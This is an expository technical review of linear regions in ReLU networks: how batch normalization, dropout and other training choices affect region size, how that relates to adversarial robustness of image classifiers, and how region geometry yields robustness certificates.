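In high dimensions, the distance to a region's edge along one random path is a poor estimate of the distance to the nearest edge. The walls are only 0.01 from the middle of the slab, but a random direction in 784 dimensions points mostly along the slab, so a path in that direction has about an even chance of running more than 0.4 before it meets a wall. Only about one path in six would meet a wall within 0.2. At least one of a hundred paths almost certainly would, but even those hundred paths would make the wall seem farther away than it is.

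Local complexity doesn't require choosing a path or a radius. Patel and Montúfar take the total area of the region boundaries inside a tiny ball around an input, divide it by the ball's volume, and average the result over small random changes to the network's biases and then over the data. This measures the density of boundaries regardless of their direction, so it doesn't determine the inradius. Parallel boundaries spaced 0.001 apart have a density of 1,000 and create regions with an inradius of 0.0005. A grid of 784-dimensional cubes with sides of 0.784 has the same average density, because it has boundaries facing in all 784 directions, but each cube's inradius is 0.392, which is 784 times as large.

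## How do inradii differ between training methods?

Zhang and Wu compared the inradii from plain training with those from training with batch normalization or dropout. Batch normalization gave the smallest inradii, while dropout mainly narrowed the regions at the decision boundary.

### The networks

Dropout randomly switches off some neurons at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one neuron. After training, the network uses all its neurons.

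Zhang and Wu trained their MNIST network, with its three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, in a plain version, a version with batch normalization before each ReLU, and a version with dropout after each ReLU. They trained each version at two learning rates, 0.001 and 0.0001, making six settings in all. (The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights.) The other settings were the same throughout, including early stopping, which ends training before the network overfits. Test accuracy hardly varied:

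| Learning rate | Plain | Batch normalization | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| 0.0001 | 98.0% | 98.3% | 98.2% |

The convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 also had similar accuracies, at 68.2% for the plain version, 70.1% with batch normalization and 69.2% with dropout. These are far below the accuracies of larger convolutional networks on the same dataset. All three networks used a learning rate of 0.001, because other rates led to significantly different accuracies, which would have made the regions harder to compare.

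### The inradius distributions

On MNIST, batch normalization gave smaller inradii than plain training. Dropout most clearly affected decision regions, which contain the decision boundary between a test image and the mean image of another class. On CIFAR-10, both methods reduced the inradii, and dropout again affected decision regions more than manifold regions, which are the regions around the test images.

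The higher learning rate spread the MNIST inradii over a wider range. With batch normalization, the distribution depended less on the learning rate. Zhang and Wu connect this to earlier evidence that batch normalization allows training at higher learning rates.

Decision regions were usually narrower than manifold regions. Adversarial regions, which contain the decision boundary between a test image and its adversarial example, had inradii more like those of manifold regions. Zhang and Wu conclude that adversarial decision boundaries are fundamentally different from normal ones, but the similarity may simply be due to proximity. An adversarial example is close to the original image, so the decision boundary between them is close too, and neighbouring regions share many of the same walls. The mean image of another class is much farther away. An adversarial region can even be the manifold region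 itself, if the prediction changes before the line between the two images reaches the region's edge. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

The evidence for all these differences is limited. Zhang and Wu show the inradii only as plotted distributions, without means or medians, so we can't tell by what factor batch normalization shrinks them. They don't report the dropout rate or whether they repeated the training with different random seeds. They also didn't measure robust accuracy or include any adversarially trained networks, so the inradii can't be compared with resistance to attack. There appears to be no published replication, although a brief search could have missed one.

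### Narrow in one direction or in many

Batch normalization and dropout may narrow regions in different ways. Zhang and Wu calculated the angle between every pair of hyperplanes around a test image. The hyperplanes were closer to perpendicular with batch normalization than in the plain network, and closer to parallel with dropout. Zhang and Wu illustrate this with a single manifold region but say that the pattern holds for almost all manifold regions. They included redundant hyperplanes, which do not bound the region, so the angles between the hyperplanes that do bound it could be different.

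Nearly parallel walls tend to produce regions like the thin slab in the previous section, while walls that face many directions can make a region small in every direction. Zhang and Wu's pictures of much smaller networks, with 20 neurons per layer, fit this explanation. In a two-dimensional slice of the input space, batch normalization and dropout both produced many more regions than plain training. The batch-normalized network's regions were fairly uniform in size, whereas many of the dropout network's boundaries ran in similar directions and clustered around the decision boundary. Zhang and Wu found the same patterns in networks with 10 neurons per layer, trained to separate two interlocking spirals in the plane, where the picture shows the whole input space rather than a slice.

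### How many classes does a region contain?

Zhang and Wu also counted the classes that the network predicts somewhere within each manifold region. For each of the ten classes, they found the point in the region where that class's probability is highest, and counted the class if the network predicts it there. The distortion is the distance from the test image to the farthest of these ten points. The table gives averages over 1,000 test images.

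| Measure | Data and learning rate | Plain | Batch normalization | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes per region | MNIST, 0.001 | 1.116 | 1.083 | 1.012 |
| Classes per region | MNIST, 0.0001 | 8.766 | 2.622 | 1.048 |
| Classes per region | CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 7.811 | 9.984 | 2.901 |
| Distortion | MNIST, 0.001 | 26.35 | 14.90 | 25.28 |
| Distortion | MNIST, 0.0001 | 23.81 | 7.61 | 25.41 |
| Distortion | CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 27.08 | 20.85 | 25.25 |

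The class counts are lower bounds because the method can miss a class. For example, a class might reach its highest probability, 49%, at a point where another class has 51%, but be the most probable class elsewhere in the region, with 34% against 33% for each of two others. An exact check would solve one linear program per class to test whether that class's score can be the highest anywhere in the region.

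The distortions measure how far these regions extend. On the scale that Zhang and Wu use, an MNIST digit with 150 non-zero pixels is at most 2√150, or about 24.5, from a blank image. In the plain network trained at the higher learning rate, the average region extends farther than that from its test image, to nearly half the diameter of the pixel box. With batch normalization and the lower learning rate, the average distortion is 7.61. Batch normalization reduced the distortion in all three comparisons, by 43% and 68% on MNIST and by 23% on CIFAR-10. It also reduced the inradius, so the regions are smaller by both measures.

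Dropout had little effect on distortion, so its manifold regions extend about as far as those of a plain network, but they contain far fewer classes. At the lower learning rate, the plain network's regions contain 8.766 classes on average, so at least 86% of them contain more than one class. The dropout network's regions contain 1.048 classes on average, so at most 5% of them contain more than one.

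Smaller regions have less room for a decision boundary, but they do not always contain fewer classes. They do in the MNIST results for batch normalization, but not in the CIFAR-10 results, where batch normalization reduced the distortion from 27.08 to 20.85 and raised the average number of classes per region from 7.811 to 9.984. So at least 98% of the batch-normalized network's regions contain all ten classes.

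The learning rate had an even larger effect on the number of classes. Lowering it raised the plain network's average on MNIST from 1.116 to 8.766, although the distortion fell slightly. Size therefore can't be the main reason for the change. Whether another class appears in a region also depends on how far ahead the predicted class is at the test image, how quickly that lead shrinks in each direction, and how far the region extends in the directions where the lead shrinks fastest. Two regions of the same size can differ in all of these. Zhang and Wu don't report them separately, so their results don't show which was responsible.

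The number of classes in a region doesn't determine how vulnerable the test image is. Other classes in the region may appear only far from the image, and the decision boundary may be just beyond a nearby edge even if the region contains a single class.

### The distance from the data to the nearest edge

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, studied how the boundary distance depends on the number of neurons and how it changes during training.

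Hanin and Rolnick proved that in a randomly initialized network, the average distance from a point to the nearest region boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons. The proof starts from the total area A of the region boundaries per unit of volume, which is essentially the density that Patel and Montúfar later called local complexity. The points within a small distance ε of a boundary form a layer of thickness ε on each side of it, so they make up roughly a fraction 2εA of the space. If ε is 1/(4A), at least half of all points are farther than ε from any boundary, so the average distance is at least 1/(8A). The bound follows because they also showed that A is roughly proportional to the number of neurons at initialization, rather than growing exponentially with depth.

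The theorem gives only a lower limit, and a weak one if the biases are all very similar. In their experiments, Hanin and Rolnick drew the initial biases from a distribution with a standard deviation of only 0.001, so the measured distances are more informative than the theorem. They trained fully connected networks of several sizes on MNIST, reaching test accuracies of 95% to 98%, and measured the boundary distance at 10,000 points. For a network with N neurons, the average distance rose quickly at first and then fell more slowly, staying between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training.

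They speculate that the regions may first expand as the network learns general patterns, then contract as it fits individual examples. Individual distances also vary widely around the averages. In a network with four layers of 16 neurons, they varied by many orders of magnitude from point to point, both before and after training.

If the same range applied to the MNIST networks that Zhang and Wu trained, with 3,072 hidden neurons each, the average boundary distance would be between 0.00013 and 0.00049. A typical image would be less than 0.001 from the nearest edge of its region, while the region would extend about 25 in some other direction. These estimates are rough because the two experiments initialized their networks differently and may not have scaled the pixels the same way.

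Hanin and Rolnick didn't test batch normalization or dropout, so their results don't show whether batch normalization, which shrinks the inradius, also brings the edges closer to the data.

### Fewer boundaries near the data

Training also changes where the boundaries are. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) counted transitions, which are neurons switching on or off, along closed paths through the input space. Some paths were random ellipses, which almost never come near a real image. Others passed through three MNIST training images, either of the same digit or of different digits.

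In a network that classified every training image correctly, the density of transitions was roughly constant along the random ellipses. Along the ellipses through training images, it dropped sharply near each image. It was also lower between images of the same digit than between images of different digits. Blends of two images of the same digit look more like real digits, so the lower density between them also suggests that boundaries are sparser near the data.

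The decision regions that Zhang and Wu measured were narrower than the manifold regions, and they suggest this is because a network needs more pieces to approximate a curved decision boundary. Another possible reason is that a point partway between a digit and the mean image of another class is unlike any real digit, and the boundaries between linear regions are denser in such places. Comparing decision regions with equally unrealistic regions that don't contain a decision boundary would help to separate the two explanations.

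Hanin and Rolnick found similar boundary distances whether they started from training images, test images or random points with the same mean and variance in each pixel. This is compatible with the drop in transitions near training images, because the boundary distance depends only on the nearest boundary, whereas the transition count includes every boundary that a particular path crosses. A boundary that runs nearly parallel to the path can be very close to an image without adding a transition nearby.

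Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed in a single training choice. They counted transitions along paths made by shifting a test image sideways, which stay close to realistic images. Networks trained on correct labels tended to have fewer transitions than networks trained on random labels, and training on shifted copies of the images also reduced the number. Both changes also improved generalization, narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy. Computing each training step from a small batch rather than the full training set improved generalization as well, but without a matching fall in transitions.

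Transition counts were much less useful for comparing networks of different sizes. Across 2,160 CIFAR-10 networks that fitted their training data perfectly, the counts didn't generally track the generalization gap, because larger networks have more neurons that can switch. This fits the result that boundary distance depends mainly on the number of neurons, and it means comparisons between training methods need to use networks of the same size.

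### Training without labels

More recent experiments have measured the number of regions under other training methods, though not their inradii. Muthivhi and van Zyl compared four self-supervised methods, which don't use labels, with three methods that do. The self-supervised methods train a network to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly. SimCLR and MoCo also push the representations of different images apart, whereas SimSiam and BYOL don't. The table shows the number of regions in a two-dimensional slice through three images, for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

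| Method | Labels | MNIST accuracy | MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Yes | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| Triplet loss | Yes | 85.3% | 7,365 | 82.0% | 41,413 |
| SupCon | Yes | 85.6% | 11,349 | 80.7% | 40,988 |
| SimCLR | No | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
| MoCo | No | 66.4% | 8,731 | 70.9% | 35,996 |
| SimSiam | No | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |
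| BYOL | No | 67.7% | 3,730 | 76.4% | 20,946 |

Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised methods need far fewer regions for comparable accuracy, which describes SimCLR reasonably well. Earlier in training, SupCon had about 7,200 regions at 83.7% accuracy, roughly 1.7 times as many as SimCLR had at almost the same accuracy. But most of the self-supervised networks were clearly less accurate than the supervised ones, and on MNIST, MoCo had more regions than the triplet-loss network. The methods also used different learning rates, and MoCo used smaller batches, so the use of labels may not account for the whole difference.

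They suggest that pulling two copies of an image together merges regions, because the copies come to share activation patterns, and that pushing different images apart splits regions. The low counts for SimSiam and BYOL fit this explanation.

Large regions can also mean that training has failed. When Muthivhi and van Zyl removed the component that stops SimSiam from giving every image the same representation, the network lost about 95% of its regions within roughly 150 training steps. A network can give every input the same output without any region boundaries, so region size is not very informative without the network's accuracy.

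### Random labels and the choice of optimizer

*Expressivity Saturation* describes another case where a network that fails to learn loses most of its regions. Its networks were trained on random labels, which they could only memorize. They had two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons, small enough to count every region in a square of the input space exactly. They started with about 1,151 regions. After 10,000 passes through the data, networks trained on 500 points averaged 3,929 regions, but those trained on 10,000 points averaged 68 and had failed to form a useful decision boundary.

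This doesn't contradict the finding that random labels increase transitions, because Novak and colleagues included only networks that had memorized their random labels completely. With a fixed batch size, the network trained on 10,000 points also took about twenty times as many training steps as the one trained on 500.

The number of regions also depended heavily on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. With 5,000 points, networks trained with Adam ended with 452 regions on average, compared with 962 for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler method. The paper describes both as collapsed, but 962 is only 16% below the starting number. Zhang and Wu used Adam for all their networks, so their inradii may not be typical of networks trained with SGD.

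### Pulling boundaries towards the data

Training can also increase the number of regions near a network's data. Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, do this by adding a penalty on the size of the pre-activations. The penalty is strongest at the start of training and fades to zero by the end. They prove that, under certain conditions, each additional neuron whose boundary crosses a small neighbourhood of a data point adds at least one region there.

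A network could reduce this penalty by scaling down its weights and biases, without moving any boundaries. To check that the boundaries had moved, Wei and colleagues measured the distances from data points to the neurons' hyperplanes in networks with two inputs, and found that they were smaller with the penalty. The penalized networks also had more regions by exact count, with and without batch normalization, and they learned faster early in training.

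On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the penalty again sped up early learning, and final accuracy was about the same or slightly higher. Wei and colleagues didn't count the regions of those networks or test any of their networks against adversarial attacks.

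## Does batch normalization, which shrinks regions, make networks easier to attack?

Networks with batch normalization are usually easier to attack than similar networks without it. They also had smaller inradii in Zhang and Wu's experiments, as the conjecture would predict. But the measurements of region size and robustness come from different networks, and other explanations account for the vulnerability at least as well.

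### Where batch normalization puts the boundaries

Suppose a neuron receives inputs u and computes w·u + b. In the first layer, u is the image itself, and in later layers it is the output of the previous layer. The neuron's average pre-activation over a batch is w·ū + b, where ū is the batch centroid (the average of the inputs). Batch normalization subtracts this average, so the bias b cancels. If s is the standard deviation of w·u over the batch, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift, the neuron switches on or off where

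w·u = w·ū + δs, with δ = −β/γ.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* and call δ the standardized offset. (The version here omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) The hyperplane's distance from the centroid is |δ|s/‖w‖, whatever the value of b.

For example, suppose a neuron computes 3u + 5 from a single input u, and a batch contains the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Without batch normalization, the neuron switches at u = −1.67, far outside the batch. With batch normalization and the usual starting values, γ = 1 and β = 0, it switches at 0.4, the batch average. If β rises to 0.5, it switches at about 0.32. Changing the 5 would not affect the 0.4 or the 0.32.

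*Batch Normalization Explained* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022) proves that, when δ = 0, subtracting the batch mean shifts each hyperplane to the position where its average squared distance from the batch is smallest. All of a layer's hyperplanes then pass through the centroid. The average squared distance is still s²/‖w‖², the variance of the batch in the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane, so the hyperplanes aren't right next to every data point. A nonzero offset makes the average squared distance 1 + δ² times as large.

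Balestriero and Baraniuk also counted the boundaries crossing small balls around 100 CIFAR training images, using a convolutional network with random weights. They found more boundaries with batch normalization than with zero or random biases. Batch normalization did not concentrate boundaries around random images with the same mean and variance. It therefore moves boundaries towards real images even before training.

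### From nearby boundaries to small regions

Hyperplanes that pass near the data don't necessarily make small regions. With two inputs and δ = 0, a layer of 128 neurons cuts the plane into only 256 wedges that meet at the centroid, and each wedge can contain large balls away from its tip. Once training gives the neurons different offsets, their lines can cross at different points and make up to 8,257 regions.

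Qi and colleagues count the regions in a window, a cube that contains every input within r of the centroid in each coordinate. A hyperplane cuts the window exactly when

|δ|s < r‖w‖₁ with batch normalization, or

|w·ū + b| < r‖w‖₁ without it,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Barring coincidences such as three lines meeting at one point in the plane, the number of regions is one, plus the number of hyperplanes that cut the window, plus the number of pairs that cross inside it, and so on for larger groups.

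They use this count to prove a lower bound on the number of regions in the window. With batch normalization, the bound depends on the offsets, the weights and the spread of the batch, but not on the biases or the batch's location. For instance, if a window around the centroid contains the whole batch, every hyperplane with |δ| < 1 cuts it (again ignoring the tiny constant). Without batch normalization, some choice of biases always moves every hyperplane out of the window and leaves a single region, so the best lower bound that holds for all biases is 1.

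The bound doesn't prove that trained networks with batch normalization have more regions, because training wouldn't normally produce such unhelpful biases in a network without it. Qi and colleagues treat the claim about trained networks as a hypothesis and test it. On three datasets with two inputs, single-layer networks with batch normalization had 1.5 to 3.4 times as many regions in the window as those without. Networks with three or five hidden layers had 5 to 15 times as many. In the single-layer networks, at least 80% of the difference came from hyperplanes crossing each other more often inside the window, rather than from more hyperplanes cutting it.

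On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet), the share of hyperplanes that cut the window was at least as high with batch normalization as without it, in all three hidden layers examined and at every radius from 0.01 upwards. At smaller radii, the shares differed by at most 5 percentage points and were sometimes higher without batch normalization. The paper reports these shares as curves rather than in a table.

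The cut rates don't give the distance from any real image to the edge of its region, because the window is centred on an average of many images, which for MNIST is a grey blur rather than a digit. In deeper layers, the two networks may also represent images on different scales, which would make windows of the same radius hard to compare.

The theory also applies to the network during training, whereas Zhang and Wu measured inradii on the finished network, which uses stored averages instead of batch statistics. If the stored averages are close to those of the training data, the hyperplanes should still pass near the data, but the offset formula is no longer exact. Qi and colleagues counted regions at inference in their two-input experiments, so the larger counts there are not just an effect of using batch statistics.

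### Attacks on networks with and without batch normalization

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained pairs of networks with and without batch normalization and attacked both. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, made similar comparisons with other networks. The table shows some of their results. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and VGG and ResNet are families of convolutional networks.

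| Study | Data and network | Attack size | Ordinary accuracy, without → with | Robust accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galloway and colleagues | MNIST, fully connected | 0.1 in ℓ∞ | 98.0% → 97.9% | 66.7% → 22.9% |
| Galloway and colleagues | SVHN, VGG8 | 0.03 in ℓ∞ | 92.6% → 94.5% | 27.1% → 10% |
| Galloway and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 0.03 in ℓ∞ | 87.9% → 88.7% | 52.9% → 35.7% |
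| Benz and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.25 in ℓ2 | 92.2% → 95.6% | 29.2% → 9.2% |
| Benz and colleagues | ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.25 in ℓ2 | 71.6% → 73.4% | 15.6% → 6.0% |
| Benz and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.25 in ℓ2 | 71.6% → 76.5% | 28.0% → 19.5% |

The attack sizes aren't comparable between the two papers, because Galloway and colleagues rescaled the images to have zero mean and unit variance. Within every row, though, batch normalization improves ordinary accuracy or barely changes it, but sharply lowers robust accuracy.

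The MNIST network is the most similar to those whose inradii Zhang and Wu measured. It is fully connected and has two hidden layers. Applying batch normalization to only one of them lowered robust accuracy by 44 percentage points.

Other settings can affect robustness as much as batch normalization does. When Galloway and colleagues enlarged the MNIST images to 56 × 56 pixels and added weight decay, which penalizes large weights, robust accuracy rose from 8.6% to 66.2% with batch normalization and from 53.2% to 87.9% without it. The normalized network with weight decay was more robust than the unnormalized network without it, although its ordinary accuracy fell by two points.

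These accuracies are only upper bounds on robustness, and Galloway and colleagues say their tests were not a formal security evaluation. An attack can fail because the network's gradients are uninformative, even when there is an adversarial example nearby. To check for this on ImageNet, they made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on another. Examples made on an unnormalized VGG11 did more damage to normalized networks than examples made on a normalized VGG11 did to unnormalized ones.

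That comparison is inconclusive because it changes both the source and the target of the attack. With the unnormalized VGG11 as the source in both cases, the normalized VGG13 kept 42.9% accuracy and the unnormalized VGG13 kept 37.8%. Benz and colleagues later found that adversarial examples from unnormalized networks transfer better, which could explain the original result. Their direct attacks with a different objective (the Carlini–Wagner attack) are better evidence. These lowered accuracy by similar amounts, although they also use gradients.

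More recent results support the same conclusion. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that removing batch normalization made networks more robust to attack but noticeably reduced their test accuracy. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) compares matched networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST under random noise and other perturbations, such as offsets to whole rows or columns of pixels. The networks with batch normalization often stayed accurate at low noise levels, then deteriorated more sharply as the noise grew. This is weaker evidence about attacks, because random noise isn't aimed in the most damaging direction.

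### Are small regions the reason?

Benz and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to non-robust features, patterns that help a network predict the right class but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. They built training images whose robust features indicated one class and whose non-robust features indicated another. The network with batch normalization relied on the robust features at first, then mostly switched to the non-robust ones, while the network without it relied on the robust features throughout. On a dataset with only non-robust features, the network without batch normalization never did better than chance.

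This account leaves out linear regions, but they could still play a role. A network may need many small regions to learn non-robust features, or it may learn these features simply because batch normalization makes training more effective.

Other forms of normalization are a harder test for the conjecture. Benz and colleagues found that the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet50 fell from 29.2% without normalization to 9.2% with batch normalization, 7.2% with layer normalization and 6.4% with group normalization. Layer and group normalization compute a new mean and standard deviation for each input, even at inference. Dividing by a standard deviation that changes with the input makes the network curved, so it generally has no linear regions. Small linear regions therefore can't be what makes these networks vulnerable, although boundaries where neurons switch on and off could still be dense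 near their data.

*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) attributes the vulnerability to batch normalization's stored averages, which no longer match the data when an attack shifts it. This mismatch can't explain why layer and group normalization also reduce robustness, because they don't use stored averages.

Adversarial training also suggests that placing hyperplanes near the data isn't enough to make a network vulnerable. When Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet18 only on attacked CIFAR-10 images, batch normalization had no effect on its robust accuracy. The offset formula still applies during this kind of training, so if nearby hyperplanes were enough, the normalized network should have been less robust here too. But adversarial training may have changed the offsets enough to move the hyperplanes away, and Benz and colleagues can't rule that out because they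 didn't measure the regions.

Larger gradients are another possible cause. Galloway and colleagues connect their findings to a theoretical result that batch normalization makes gradients explode in very deep networks. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* points to the spectral norm of the normalization layers, the largest factor by which a layer can stretch a vector. Dividing by a small standard deviation makes a layer's output steeper without moving that layer's own hyperplanes, so gradients can grow even if the regions stay the same size. Steeper outputs bring the decision boundary closer only if the predicted class's score lead doesn't grow in proportion.

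*Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) also focuses on steepness. It corrects the batch's estimated mean and variance, which lowers a local limit on how fast the output can change, and suggests this may improve robustness.

Differences in learning rate explain less of the vulnerability. Batch normalization allows higher learning rates, but Galloway and colleagues used the same rate for both VGG8 networks in the table's CIFAR-10 comparison. In a longer experiment, they started the normalized VGG8 at ten times the learning rate of the unnormalized one, and its robust accuracy was still lower, at 40.6% compared with 55.6%.

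Balestriero and Baraniuk argue that batch normalization forces the network to leave a wider margin around the training images, because the mean and standard deviation vary from batch to batch and shift the decision boundary slightly during training. If so, batch normalization could make networks harder to attack in this respect even while it shrinks regions. Their evidence is indirect, because they found that adding more of this variation raised ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.34% to 93.68% but didn't report the margin. The attack results suggest that any benefit from a wider margin is too small to offset the harm.

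The best support for the conjecture comes from Benz and colleagues, who compared the gradient of the classification error at each image with the gradient at a slightly perturbed copy. Throughout ordinary training, the two gradients were less similar in networks with batch normalization, as one would expect if the perturbation crossed more region boundaries. Training the network to keep the gradients similar greatly increased robust accuracy, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. But gradient similarity also depends on how sharply the function bends at each boundary, so a network with many slight bends could have tiny regions and very similar gradients.

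### Region size and robustness in the same networks

No published study appears to have measured both inradius or boundary distance and robust accuracy in the same networks with batch normalization. Zhang and Wu didn't report robust accuracy, Galloway et al. and Benz et al. didn't measure regions, and Qi et al. didn't test robustness.

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, come closest to answering this question. They tracked accuracy under PGD and an estimate of local complexity in the same networks, including a ResNet18 with batch normalization removed. They report that grokking, a rise in performance long after a network has fitted its training data, does not happen with batch normalization. This could be because batch normalization keeps region boundaries close to the data, which would fit the conjecture, but batch normalization could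 also affect the regions and the robustness separately.

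## When does region size rule out an adversarial perturbation?

Croce and colleagues proved that a data point has no adversarial perturbation nearby if it is far from both the edge of its linear region and the decision boundary of the region's affine function. The inradius gives no such guarantee. A data point in a tiny region can also still be far from any adversarial example.

### The theorem

Inside the region that contains a data point x, the score of each class s is an affine function f_s with gradient v_s. Suppose the network predicts class c at x. The scores of c and s are equal on a hyperplane, and d_D(x) is the distance from x to the nearest of these hyperplanes:

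d_D(x) = the minimum over all classes s ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_s(x)) / ‖v_c − v_s‖.

The distance d_D(x) is calculated in the same way as the boundary distance d_B(x), but with score leads in place of pre-activations. It isn't always the distance to the network's actual decision boundary, because the hyperplanes extend beyond the region, where the network computes a different affine function.

The theorem has two cases:

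- If d_B(x) ≤ d_D(x), no perturbation smaller than d_B(x) changes the predicted class, so d_B(x) is a certificate.
- If d_D(x) ≤ d_B(x), the minimal adversarial perturbation is exactly d_D(x).

The network is identical to the region's affine function within a distance of d_B(x), and that function's prediction doesn't change within a distance of d_D(x). The network's prediction therefore stays the same up to the smaller of the two distances. If d_D(x) is smaller, the nearest point on the hyperplane is still in the region, so the network's two scores are equal there and its decision boundary passes through that point.

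In this form, the theorem does not account for the limits on pixel values. The nearest point on a hyperplane might require a pixel darker than black, in which case the smallest legal perturbation is larger than d_D(x). Croce and colleagues therefore measure distances only to legal images. These distances have no simple formula, but each can be found by optimizing over one variable. Few walls need this optimization, because the ordinary distance is never larger than the corrected one and so is enough to rule out most walls. The correction raised their lower bounds by 20% on average.

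*Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* derives the same lower bound, the smaller of the two distances, and calls it the simplex certificate. The certificate took 0.0037 seconds to compute for an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, compared with 0.7 to 1.3 seconds for three other certification methods. The other methods' timings come from earlier papers, so differences in hardware or code may explain part of the gap.

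### The same regions with different robustness

The 3-4-5 triangle, whose inradius is 1, illustrates both cases. Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the outputs of its three neurons, and suppose the difference between the scores of two classes is 3h₁ + 5h₂ + h₃ − 13. Inside the triangle all three neurons are on, so the difference is

3x₁ + 5x₂ + (12 − 3x₁ − 4x₂) − 13 = x₂ − 1,

and the decision boundary is the line x₂ = 1.

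At the point (1, 1.5), the nearest edge of the triangle is 0.6 away and the line is 0.5 away, so the minimal adversarial perturbation is exactly 0.5. At (0.2, 1.5), the line is again 0.5 away, but the left edge is only 0.2 away, so the theorem guarantees only that no perturbation smaller than 0.2 changes the class. The minimal perturbation is still 0.5, because the decision boundary bends away from the point beyond the left edge.

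The inradius is twice the minimal perturbation at both points, so it is not a lower bound on that perturbation. The centre of the insphere, (1, 1), lies on the decision boundary, where an arbitrarily small perturbation can change the class.

Changing the constant −13 moves the decision boundary but leaves every region as it was. The first three rows of the table show what happens at (0.2, 1.5):

| Network | Inradius | Boundary distance | Minimal adversarial perturbation |
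|---|---|---|---|
| Constant −13.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Constant −13 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Constant −11 | 1 | 0.2 | None exists |
| Constant −13, two extra neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50001 |

With −13.4, the decision boundary inside the triangle is x₂ = 1.4, which is closer to the point than any edge, so the theorem gives the minimal perturbation exactly. With −11, the difference is positive for every input, because 3h₁ + 5h₂ + h₃ is never less than 12. The network then always predicts the same class, so no perturbation can change its prediction, but it is useless as a classifier.

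The last row shows the opposite situation, where the regions shrink and the decisions hardly change. The two extra neurons have pre-activations x₁ − 0.19 and x₁ − 0.21, and each adds its output to the score difference with a weight of only 0.001. They cut the triangle into three pieces, leaving the point in the middle of a strip 0.02 wide. More neurons of this kind could make the regions as small as one likes. (With a weight of zero, the pieces would be separate activation regions but would still form a single linear region.)

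A small region therefore limits what the theorem can prove, but it doesn't show that the network is vulnerable. The certificate can't exceed d_B(x), which can't exceed the inradius if both are measured to the same walls. The theorem doesn't apply outside the region, where the decision boundary may be just past the edge or hundreds of regions away.

A large region doesn't rule out an adversarial perturbation of a data point inside it if the decision boundary runs through the region. Some of the manifold regions that Zhang and Wu measured contained nearly all ten classes.

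### How much the theorem proves in practice

In normally trained networks, few test images meet the condition for an exact answer. Croce and colleagues checked nine such networks, covering three datasets and three architectures. The highest share of test images that met the condition was 1.12%, for a fully connected network that classified German traffic signs. For the three convolutional networks, the share rounded to 0.00%.

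The certificate from d_B is also weak in these networks. For example, Croce and colleagues trained an MNIST network normally, with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. An attack changed its predictions with perturbations averaging 0.98 in ℓ2, while a certification method based on convex optimization proved an average lower bound of 0.34. If the boundary distances were in the range Hanin and Rolnick measured, they would average at most 0.0015 in a network of this size, and the certificate from d_B would be more than 200 times smaller than the one from convex optimization. This comparison is rough because Hanin and Rolnick trained different networks.

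The theorem is much more informative for networks that Croce and colleagues trained to have larger regions. In one such network for traffic signs, it gave the exact minimal perturbation for 12,596 of 12,630 test images. They used these values to check the Carlini–Wagner attack, which many researchers treated as a reliable estimate of robustness. For 2,330 of the images, the attack's perturbations were at least 10% larger than necessary, and up to 235% larger. The attack also took almost ten times as long as computing the exact values and lower bounds.

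### Searching the neighbouring regions

A stronger certificate has to account for the network's behaviour beyond the nearest wall of the region. Croce and colleagues cross that wall and compute the affine function on the other side. If the decision boundary there is closer than any found so far, they lower their upper bound on the minimal perturbation. They then raise the lower bound to the distance of the next nearest wall, and repeat the process for up to five neighbouring regions.

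This raised the average certificate from 0.22 to 0.29 for an MNIST network trained to have larger regions, and from 0.30 to 0.41 on Fashion-MNIST. The convex method still did better, with averages of 0.69 on MNIST and 0.50 on Fashion-MNIST.

Jordan and colleagues continue the search until they find the exact minimal perturbation. Their algorithm, GeoCert, in effect expands a ball around the data point until it touches the decision boundary:

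1. Find the region that contains the data point and list its walls, along with any piece of the decision boundary inside it, in order of distance from the point.
2. Take the nearest item off the list. If it is a piece of the decision boundary, stop, because its distance is the minimal adversarial perturbation.
3. If it is a wall, cross it, add the walls and decision boundary pieces of the new region to the list, and return to step 2.

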